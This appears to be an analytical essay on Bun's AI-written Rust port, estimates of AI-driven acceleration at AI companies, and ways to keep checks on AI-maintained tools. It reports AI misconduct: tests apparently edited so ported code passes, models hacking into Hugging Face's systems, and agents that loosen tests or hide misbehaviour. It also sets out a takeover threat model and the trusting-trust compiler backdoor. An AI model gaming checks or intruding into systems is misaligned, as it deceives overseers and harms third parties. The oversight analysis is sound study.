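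Liu, in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, is more worried about maintenance. When Sumner merged the port, two bots had approved it and the only human reviewer had not responded. Sumner says he read a lot of the code alongside the original, but nobody could have read a million lines in 11 days. Liu expected the new Bun to work well at first. But he thinks that translating one function at a time can break unwritten rules that span many functions, and that the tests can miss it. Such a fault might surface months later as a crash that nobody knows how to investigate.

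heise's *AI Porting* reports that other critics complained that some old tests had been changed so the Rust version would pass. One commenter on the merge pointed to a test that now passed because of an added delay. Sumner says the port skipped or deleted no tests, but existing tests could still have been edited. Adding a delay can legitimately fix a test that depends on timing, or it can hide a bug. One example doesn't show how common such changes were, but every altered test weakens the claim that both versions passed the same suite.

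### Unsafe code and the first memory faults

In *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars*, the blogger nlsmdn counted more than 13,000 `unsafe` blocks in the new code, spread across 56 per cent of its files. Deno, another JavaScript runtime written in Rust, has about 3,000 in a codebase a little under half the size, so Bun has about twice as many relative to its size. This looks odd in a project whose purpose was memory safety.

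The `unsafe` blocks contain about 27,000 of some 780,000 lines, or 3.5 per cent. Sumner says that 78 per cent of the blocks are a single line, such as a call into one of the C or C++ libraries that Bun includes. He expects the number of blocks to fall as the team rewrites the literal translation in a more natural Rust style. The Zig code did not mark its risky lines. But the 3.5 per cent figure understates the risk, because a mistake inside an `unsafe` block can make the ordinary code around it unsafe too.

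Developers found an example within a day of the merge. A component called PathString stored the location of a piece of text without recording how long the text would last. As Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains, a program could create a PathString, free the text and then get back a reference to the freed memory. Rust's compiler is supposed to prevent this in ordinary code. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks how it uses memory, detected the fault. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which doesn't make it safer but warns programmers who call it to keep the text alive.

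Some developers commenting on Hacker News considered this a normal stage in porting code from a language without such checks. Three days after the merge, Sumner added Miri checks for parts of the code and fixed a similar fault in another component (Changelog, *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB*, 2026). The same site's weekly summary, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security problems that the team patched in the week of the merge. Some of these may well have been in the Zig version too.

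yt-dlp, a popular program for downloading videos, did not wait to see how the new version turned out. Later in May its maintainers announced in yt-dlp's *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026) that they would support no version after 1.3.14, the last one in Zig, because of "foreseeable compatibility and security issues". They also dropped some older versions for a security reason that had nothing to do with the port. devtake quotes them as alarmed that Bun's development seemed to have become "fully vibe-coded", a term for letting AI write software without examining the code. The decision is not evidence of any particular fault, since no stable Rust version existed yet. It does show that AI-written maintenance can cost a project users even when the software works, because other developers judge a tool they depend on partly by how its makers work.

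### The record since the merge

Anthropic put the new Bun into Claude Code on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of Rust source files inside the Claude Code program and making it print its Bun version. Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux, in 464 milliseconds instead of 517, and Sumner says that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. That is a very good result for replacing the runtime under a product with so many users. However, Sumner's post does not compare crash rates before and after the change, which would be the most direct test of whether the port achieved its purpose.

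Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, runs customers' programs on machines that it pauses when they are idle. After a pause, the old Bun still counted its dead database connections as live, so new requests waited forever. Prisma found that the Rust version handled this correctly and launched its service on that version before the stable release.

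The stable release took much longer than the port. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the dates Sumner announced and missed, starting with 7 July. Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The delay fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI speeds up writing code far more than delivering it, although the team also spent those weeks adding many features.

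*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release fixed over 2,900 issues, a count that covers everything since version 1.3.0, including fixes the team had already made in Zig. Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent, a much bigger change than the speed-ups of 2 to 10 per cent in Sumner's account of the port. The release notes attribute the drop to changes in garbage collection and in how Bun allocates memory, not to Rust.

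Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced another 202 fixes on 4 September. A day later, Bun released version 1.4.2 to fix two regressions from 1.4.1. One made Bun give two variables the same name when it bundled a program, so projects using the web framework Elysia failed to load. The other leaked memory because a timer kept old data in memory. Rust can't prevent this kind of leak, because the program still holds a reference to the data. Version 1.4.2 also fixed several rare crashes and a bug that closed the same file twice, which is similar to the double frees that had prompted the port.

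Version 1.4.3 followed in October with 166 fixes and another port, of Microsoft's TypeScript checker. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers state what kind of data each variable holds. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the new checker passes all 51,210 tests in TypeScript's official suite. The team did not consider this enough, so it deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects and required the new checker to report the same errors as the original, on the same lines. This is a sensible answer to Kelley's objection because it compares the two programs in situations the official tests were not written for.

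This record counts against the prediction that a codebase nobody had fully read would soon become impossible to maintain. Five months after the merge, the team was still adding features and fixing reported bugs, usually with a clear explanation of the cause. But release notes list only the bugs that somebody has solved, and a crash of the kind Liu fears would be the last to appear in them. The large number of fixes could mean either that upkeep is going well or that there is a great deal to fix.

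### Who did which part of the maintenance

Claude did far more of the eight duties of maintaining a toolchain than a SWE-bench task requires, but people kept sole responsibility for several of them.

| Duty | Claude's part in the port | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a fault | Found new faults through the compiler, tests and reviews | Users and the team had noticed the memory bugs over several years |
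| Diagnose it | Traced compiler errors, crashes and failing tests | Sumner identified the mixture of automatic and manual memory as the underlying problem |
| Decide priority | None | Sumner decided to port Bun, chose Rust and chose a literal translation |
| Change the code | Nearly all of it | Sumner corrected the workflows, mostly by prompting Claude |
| Verify the change | Reviewed every line twice and ran the tests | The team had built the test suite; Sumner checked that it ran and read part of the code |
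| Release it | None | Sumner merged the port, and Anthropic put it into Claude Code |
| Roll it back | None needed | Cautious users could stay on version 1.3.14 |
| Keep access and compute | None | Sumner set up the machine, and Anthropic supplied the model |

The most important item in the table is the test suite. Its tests are TypeScript programs that call Bun's functions and check the results, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. If the tests had been in Zig, Claude would have had to translate them too, and could have carried the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, calls the language of the tests a crucial factor.

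The agents could also answer almost any question about what the new code should do by reading the old code, so they seldom had to decide how Bun should work. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other companies can repeat the process if they have an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers $165,000 an incredible deal and says that Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

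Some other parts of an AI company's toolchain meet these conditions, including compilers, file formats and much of the software that serves models. A training system meets them less well. Tests can check its individual calculations, but the quality of the resulting model matters most, and nobody can check that thousands of times a day.

The port was also more maintenance than self-improvement. Claude Code now starts 53 milliseconds sooner and should crash less often, but neither change makes Claude better at writing the next version of Bun.

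Since the merge, Claude has taken on more of Bun's maintenance. Sumner's team now runs a fuzzer, a program that feeds Bun huge numbers of strange inputs to find crashes. It passes each crash to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix. By July the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and had led to about 15 proposed fixes. For this one type of fault, finding the bug and writing the fix happen without a person, although people still review the result.

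Automated work has grown in the rest of the project too. Piirainen counted 15,800 code changes from robobun, the project's bot, and 790 from Sumner in the month before version 1.4. He quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision, compared with 441 at React, a much older JavaScript project. Agents can evidently propose changes faster than the team can decide on them. OpenNET reports that Sumner was meanwhile looking to hire engineers with more than five years' experience of C, C++ and Rust.

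### A compiler without an original to copy

Three months before the Bun port, Anthropic had tried something similar with another kind of toolchain software, a C compiler. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed about 99% of one standard compiler test suite.

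The agents had no old code to translate, but they had an existing compiler to check against. With small test programs, each agent could work on a different bug. Compiling Linux was one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that people have developed since the 1980s. He had GCC compile most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system failed to run, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled. This let different agents look for different bugs in different files.

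Claude's compiler still had to call GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with none. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke working features, and Carlini could not get the model to solve several of the remaining problems. The agents on the Bun port used a stronger model, but they also had a finished design to copy and could stop when the tests passed. Carlini's agents had to keep extending their own design, which is closer to what maintaining a toolchain for years would require.

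## Does AI-written code speed up the development of AI?

Claude wrote a million lines of Rust for Bun in 11 days, but the stable release took another 14 weeks. Similarly, models now write most of the code at AI companies, but it isn't obvious how much sooner this leads to better models. Published figures for the speed-up at Anthropic alone range from about 2 times to 52 times, mainly because they measure different things.

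| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 per cent | May 2026 | Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase |
| 8 times | April to June 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| 4 times | March 2026 | Research staff's median estimate of their own output, compared with having no AI |
| 52 times | April 2026 | Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it |
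| 26 per cent | August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| About 2 times | October 2026 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

Only the last figure is about the pace of AI progress. The others measure things that might contribute to it.

### What the code figures count

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company merged. Anthropic's leaders have since put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The figure of over 80 per cent covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and other programs generate some of the remaining lines.

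Handing 80 per cent of a company's coding to a model doesn't necessarily increase its output, but Anthropic's engineers do produce more code. The number of lines each of them merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Staff have little reason to pad their code, since the company doesn't reward them for writing more lines. But the agents in SlopCodeBench wrote repetitive code without any such incentive.

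Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has examined what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' speed. One difficulty is that engineers also spend time on discussion, design and review. If every batch of code needs a fixed amount of this work, and it takes half of an engineer's time, even instant coding can only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would require this work to take an eighth of their time or less.

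In the 2019 review of how developers spend their time, work other than coding took at least 39 per cent, so speeding up coding alone could raise code output to at most about 2.6 times its earlier level. Anthropic's engineers have far exceeded that, so AI must have sped up much of their other work, or they must be giving each line less thought, and probably both. Anthropic says staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. This is useful, but people usually do their most valuable work first, so the extra code is probably worth less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

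Programmers outside the AI companies are also producing code faster. They made about a billion commits on GitHub in 2025. By the middle of 2026, they and their agents were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. The number of commits is a poor measure of how much useful software people are getting.

### Estimates by the people doing the work

Anthropic's March 2026 poll avoids part of this problem. Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

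Such estimates have since risen quickly. The figure of 12 times that METR collected in October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. But METR got it from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. The polls asked about different models and probably reached different people, so they can't show that productivity tripled between March and October.

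Even an accurate estimate of individual output would not measure the pace of AI progress. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week but still wait just as long for the training run to finish, or may run ten quick experiments that all fail.

### From a faster program to faster training

The 52-fold speed-up has a different weakness, in that the program Claude sped up was small and inefficient to begin with. The time a similar improvement would save in a real training run depends on how much of the run it affects.

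Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a case in which AI-written code sped up the training of an AI model. AlphaEvolve is a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind used it on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way of dividing the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

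A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3 per cent, of its former time, a saving of 18.7 per cent. If the kernel originally took a share *f* of the training time, then

`f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f = 0.053`

The kernel therefore took about 5 per cent of the training time, or about 4 per cent if "23 per cent faster" means that it took 23 per cent less time. The 1 per cent saving is rounded, so the true share could be about 3 to 8 per cent. If the share was 5.3 per cent, making the kernel 52 times faster would have cut total training time by only 5.2 per cent.

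A saving of 1 per cent is still worth having when a training run costs many millions of dollars. AlphaEvolve also took days to do work that had taken engineers months, so a company could repeat the process on many other parts of its training software. Twenty separate savings of 1 per cent would cut total training time by 18 per cent. Training would then be about 1.2 times as fast, which is a real gain but far less than 52 times.

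### Who rated the 26 per cent

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, on which an AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general request under human supervision. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Most reports say Claude led under 1 per cent in February, while Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1 per cent in March. Either way, almost all of the rise happened within about six months.

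Anthropic rated itself on a scale that Epoch AI designed. According to Mint, the company based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The latter suggests that a model did at least some of the rating. Anthropic's figures on successful coding sessions also relied on a Claude model's judgement, so a bias in Claude's judgement could affect both sets of results.

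The index may also exaggerate sudden changes. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when people stop directing the agent closely. They might stop because the agent has improved, or because they are busy and have learned to trust it. If many tasks were already close to the boundary in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large share of the work into "leads".

The index also does not measure how much time Claude saves. Suppose its percentages were shares of the time people used to spend on the work, and Claude did the work it leads ten times faster. If the 64 per cent on which it collaborates went 1.7 times faster and the work it neither leads nor collaborates on took as long as before, the whole job would go twice as fast. If collaboration made that 64 per cent only 1.2 times faster, the index score would be the same, but the whole job would go about 1.5 times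 faster.

### Anthropic's changing view of its own speed

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches that point, and it publishes updates on how close it is in its regular risk reports.

The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, but the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and one missing answer was counted as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered the danger of full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI might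 greatly accelerate research well before that. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do key parts of the work and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

Anthropic's next risk report, out by August, described research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for its models.

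The private version of the report, which METR read, put the speed-up much closer to the threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because the estimate was far too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to matter.

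Anthropic has since changed its position. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that the company put itself over the threshold in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, after METR published its own findings in November. The company based this on its current pace and on what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do as a result.

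### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use and held about fifteen interviews, but they did not try the company's unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis but did not pay METR.

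Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score.

Part of the evidence comes from an index of many benchmarks that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's index. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choices of method. When METR varied those choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

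The scores of three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, continue the steeper trend. As Mowshowitz points out, this makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a single jump in ability with no other change in the trend, although someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably see it that way.

The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks the jump explains much of the change. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times the old rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Ord's objection to the public evidence is a good one, but outsiders can't judge how well it holds up against the redacted evidence.

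METR also got a figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025 and then caught up, so comparing it with its own past would exaggerate the acceleration. Or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced.

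Progress on less tidy work could be slower or faster than the index suggests. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, and some of its benchmarks are close to saturation. But METR noted that models' mathematics scores had barely accelerated even as AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could be moving faster for reasons other than Claude. METR confidently ruled out one, faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though that number is a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

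The timing is consistent with AI having played an important role, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The interviews also suggest how AI-written code could have caused it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try many more. Another described promising directions that the company had found only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. In these accounts, AI speeds up research by reducing the work needed to test human ideas. METR also heard of early signs of more independent work, but it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

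METR's two estimates together imply that Anthropic's progress is about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and 2/1.2 is about 1.67. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range, with AI's share of the increase kept at 80 per cent.

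| Pace compared with the past | Pace if AI contributed nothing | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

These speed-ups are slight underestimates, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period. They show that METR's result doesn't contradict what Anthropic published in August. METR compared the company with its own past, while Anthropic compared it with a hypothetical version of itself without AI.

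The estimate of 1.67 could also be consistent with staff feeling 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on 44 per cent of the work that limits progress would give an overall speedup of about 1.67. The other 56 per cent would be work that AI has hardly sped up, including waiting for experiments.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

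METR has interests of its own, since it depends on companies for access. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR had little to gain from a surprising result. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

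### Different accounts from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

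This is the clearest evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its progress. It doesn't prove that Anthropic is wrong about its own progress, because Google may have used weaker agents or given them less freedom, and the two companies track ability with different indexes. Steady progress on an index can also hide some benefit from AI, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out.

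In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. The News International reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps to build its successors, and the October findings do not rule that out. The newest models may also have helped more than earlier ones. But he gave no figure, and his remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index that a company has kept for some time.

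OpenAI's September account of automating research has more information about what agents do than about how much faster the company's models improve. It includes the record number of experiments per researcher, which coincided with a large increase in chips. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Measures of output miss the time a company loses to such incidents, which should count against the time its agents save.

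### Research judgement when people remain in charge

METR's estimate does not contradict the finding that agents do badly when they run research alone. In Owen and Bye's trial, two models achieved 15 and 2 per cent of a human method's gain, and reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote for Narayanan and Kapoor's team. The agents in those tests had to choose the research direction themselves. At Anthropic, people still choose it, and the agents let them test more of their choices. A company can therefore speed up considerably even if its agents are poor independent researchers.

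Anthropic compared next steps proposed by models with those researchers had chosen, which gives some idea of how far agents are from taking over those choices. Mythos Preview proposed a better step in 64 per cent of the cases where the researcher had chosen badly, but models did so in only about 20 per cent of the cases where the researcher had chosen well. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the steps.

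The lower figure is reassuring about the judge, which evidently did not favour Claude's suggestions every time. The two figures also show how often researchers would have to go wrong before the model became the better guide overall. If *b* is the share of moments when the researcher chooses badly, the model has the better idea in this share of all moments:

`0.64b + 0.20(1 − b)`

This exceeds one half only when *b* is above 68 per cent. Good researchers presumably don't choose badly two-thirds of the time, so replacing their choices with Claude's would probably make most sessions worse. The calculation counts every choice equally, although avoiding one detour might save a week. Claude could still be valuable as an adviser, as long as the researcher can tell when its suggestion is better.

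### What the companies could publish

The most useful single measure would be how much computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. The amount falls as researchers find better methods, and unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't improve just because the company buys more chips. If the amount used to fall to a third of its previous level each year, and AI doubled the pace of research, it would now fall to a ninth each year. Companies would have to measure ability with private tasks that stay the same from year to year, and an outside group would have to check the results.

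Such a measure would show whether research was speeding up, but not whether AI was the cause. One way to find out is to compare the stages of training a model, because agents do more of the work in some than in others. If AI is responsible, progress should have accelerated most in the stages where agents took over the most work. METR saw data on progress in several of these areas, but the public version of its assessment gives no figures for individual stages.

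An experiment would show more convincingly whether AI-written code speeds up AI development. An AI company could randomly assign half of its research projects to use the previous year's agents for three months while the rest used the newest ones, with the same computing power for each project. People who did not know which agents each project had used would then test its improvements on a larger model and add up the gains that remained. If the projects with the newest agents produced twice the total gain, those agents would have doubled the pace of that research. If they ran many more experiments but produced about the same total gain, the extra code would have achieved little.

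This would deliberately slow half of the projects, and the most important training runs are too few to assign at random. McCandlish's objection would also apply to detailed results, since competitors could see where the gains are. A company could address this objection by publishing only the overall ratio, after a delay of some months, and having an outside group with full access confirm the calculation.

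## Can people still check tools that AI maintains?

An agent that maintains a company's whole toolchain also maintains the tools people use to judge its work. These include the test suites used to decide whether a change is safe, the automated reviewers that check the change, and the software used to monitor agents at work. They also include the software that produces the logs, tests and scores an outside group relies on to confirm the company's figures.

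An agent might loosen a test because it fails too often, or break a grader, without any bad intent. People can then miss both the faulty check and the problems it should have caught. The danger of self-maintenance would depend largely on whether people keep some checks that don't rely on the agents.

### Three routes to harm

AI capabilities might advance faster than the work of making them safe. For this to happen, agents would have to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and companies would have to build stronger models despite the gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour. Laws and public institutions also take years to adapt.

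However, agents can also do safety research. Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the share that went to AI-driven research. So agents don't seem to be crowding out safety work at Anthropic, although computing power is a poor measure of what that work achieves. Companies could also choose to slow down. Anthropic expects it would slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

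Another danger is that people stop understanding code they rely on. Agents would make most of the changes, engineers would stop reading them closely, and eventually something would break that the agents couldn't fix or didn't report. The early steps are already visible. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The last step is less certain, since Bun's team has so far kept fixing faults in code that nobody had fully read.

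The most extreme possibility is an AI system that runs without human upkeep. It would have to perform all eight maintenance duties reliably, and it would also need things that software skill can't provide. It would become dangerous if it acted against people's wishes and they failed to stop it.

| Need | What software skill can contribute | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More work from each chip | Factories, delivery and replacement of dead parts |
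| Power and cooling | Lower consumption | Power stations, grid connections and repairs |
| Money | Work that somebody might pay for | Customers, banks and budgets |
| Legal access | Routine management of accounts | Contracts and accounts in the name of a person or company |

These needs rule out lasting independence for any present system. But a system doesn't have to make its own chips while people keep supplying them. Installed machines can run for years, and a company will go on paying for electricity as long as the system seems useful. The needs protect people only if the checks reveal a problem and somebody is willing to cut off the supply. Anthropic thinks capable robots might soon follow AI that can improve itself, which would weaken some of the physical limits.

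### Why reading the source code is not enough

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests that AI tools might help people oversee AI research, much as high-level programming languages help them write complex software. Programmers no longer write the processor's instructions themselves, but the software still behaves roughly as they intend. However, they have to trust the compiler, and Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why that trust is hard to justify.

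Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, gave this lecture when he received the Turing Award. His argument starts from the fact that people read source code, while a computer runs the executable that a compiler makes from it. A compiler is also a program, and its developers often compile a new version with the old one.

Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose a compiler for the language C, itself written in C, doesn't recognise `\v`, the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer adds a line giving the symbol's code number, 11, and compiles the compiler. The new executable recognises the symbol, so the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source code, but each new version of the compiler inherits it from the one before.

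Harmful behaviour can persist in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that adds a hidden weakness to a particular program and passes this behaviour on whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of both the compiler and the program looks clean. He concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect someone who uses an untrusted compiler. The same applies to other programs that handle programs, and such faults are harder to detect at lower layers.

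If agents maintained the compiler as well as the programs it compiles, an engineer could read every line of source code and still not know what the machine would do. This is mostly a future problem, because AI companies can still use human-written compilers such as GCC.

### Checking one compiler with another

The American computer scientist David A. Wheeler found a way to detect such a compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proves the method correct under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler's developers built it with an earlier copy of itself, the test has three steps.

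1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect executable.

If *s* is the source code, *A* the suspect executable and *T* the second compiler, the test is whether

`compile(s, using compile(s, using T)) = A`

The program from step 1 will differ from *A*, because different compilers translate the same code differently. But if both compilers translate the source code correctly, that program and *A* behave as the code specifies, so they should produce identical output when they compile that same source code. A mismatch means something is wrong, though not necessarily that anyone intended harm. The method works only if the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

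*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that the second compiler can be slow and limited, and doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it has no hidden behaviour that affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. To show that the method worked, Wheeler tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler he had deliberately corrupted.

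A compiler that passes may still be faulty or malicious. Passing shows only that the source code accurately describes the executable, so Wheeler's answer to Thompson still depends on people reading the source code, which is getting harder as agents write more code. Hardware is harder to check than software because nobody can compare two chips as easily as two files. In a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Evron (2009) remarked that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be understood to include many other components.

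The method doesn't help people check a model's weights. Repeating the training on other machines would usually produce different weights because of small differences in the arithmetic. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from the stated code and data, and nobody can predict how the model will behave by reading that code and data.

### What counts as independent

Wheeler's test is much weaker if the same model wrote both compilers, because the model might have put the same flaw in each. Using another programming language or another copy of the model doesn't remove this risk. N-version programming has a similar problem. In this method, several teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions decides the output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write a program separately and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance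 would explain.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five harnesses, writing in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test and then ran on the same million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

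Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If failures had been independent, a group would have failed less than once on average. About 68 per cent of the possible groups never failed, while the others failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting removed faults that only one program had, but not those that two of the three shared.

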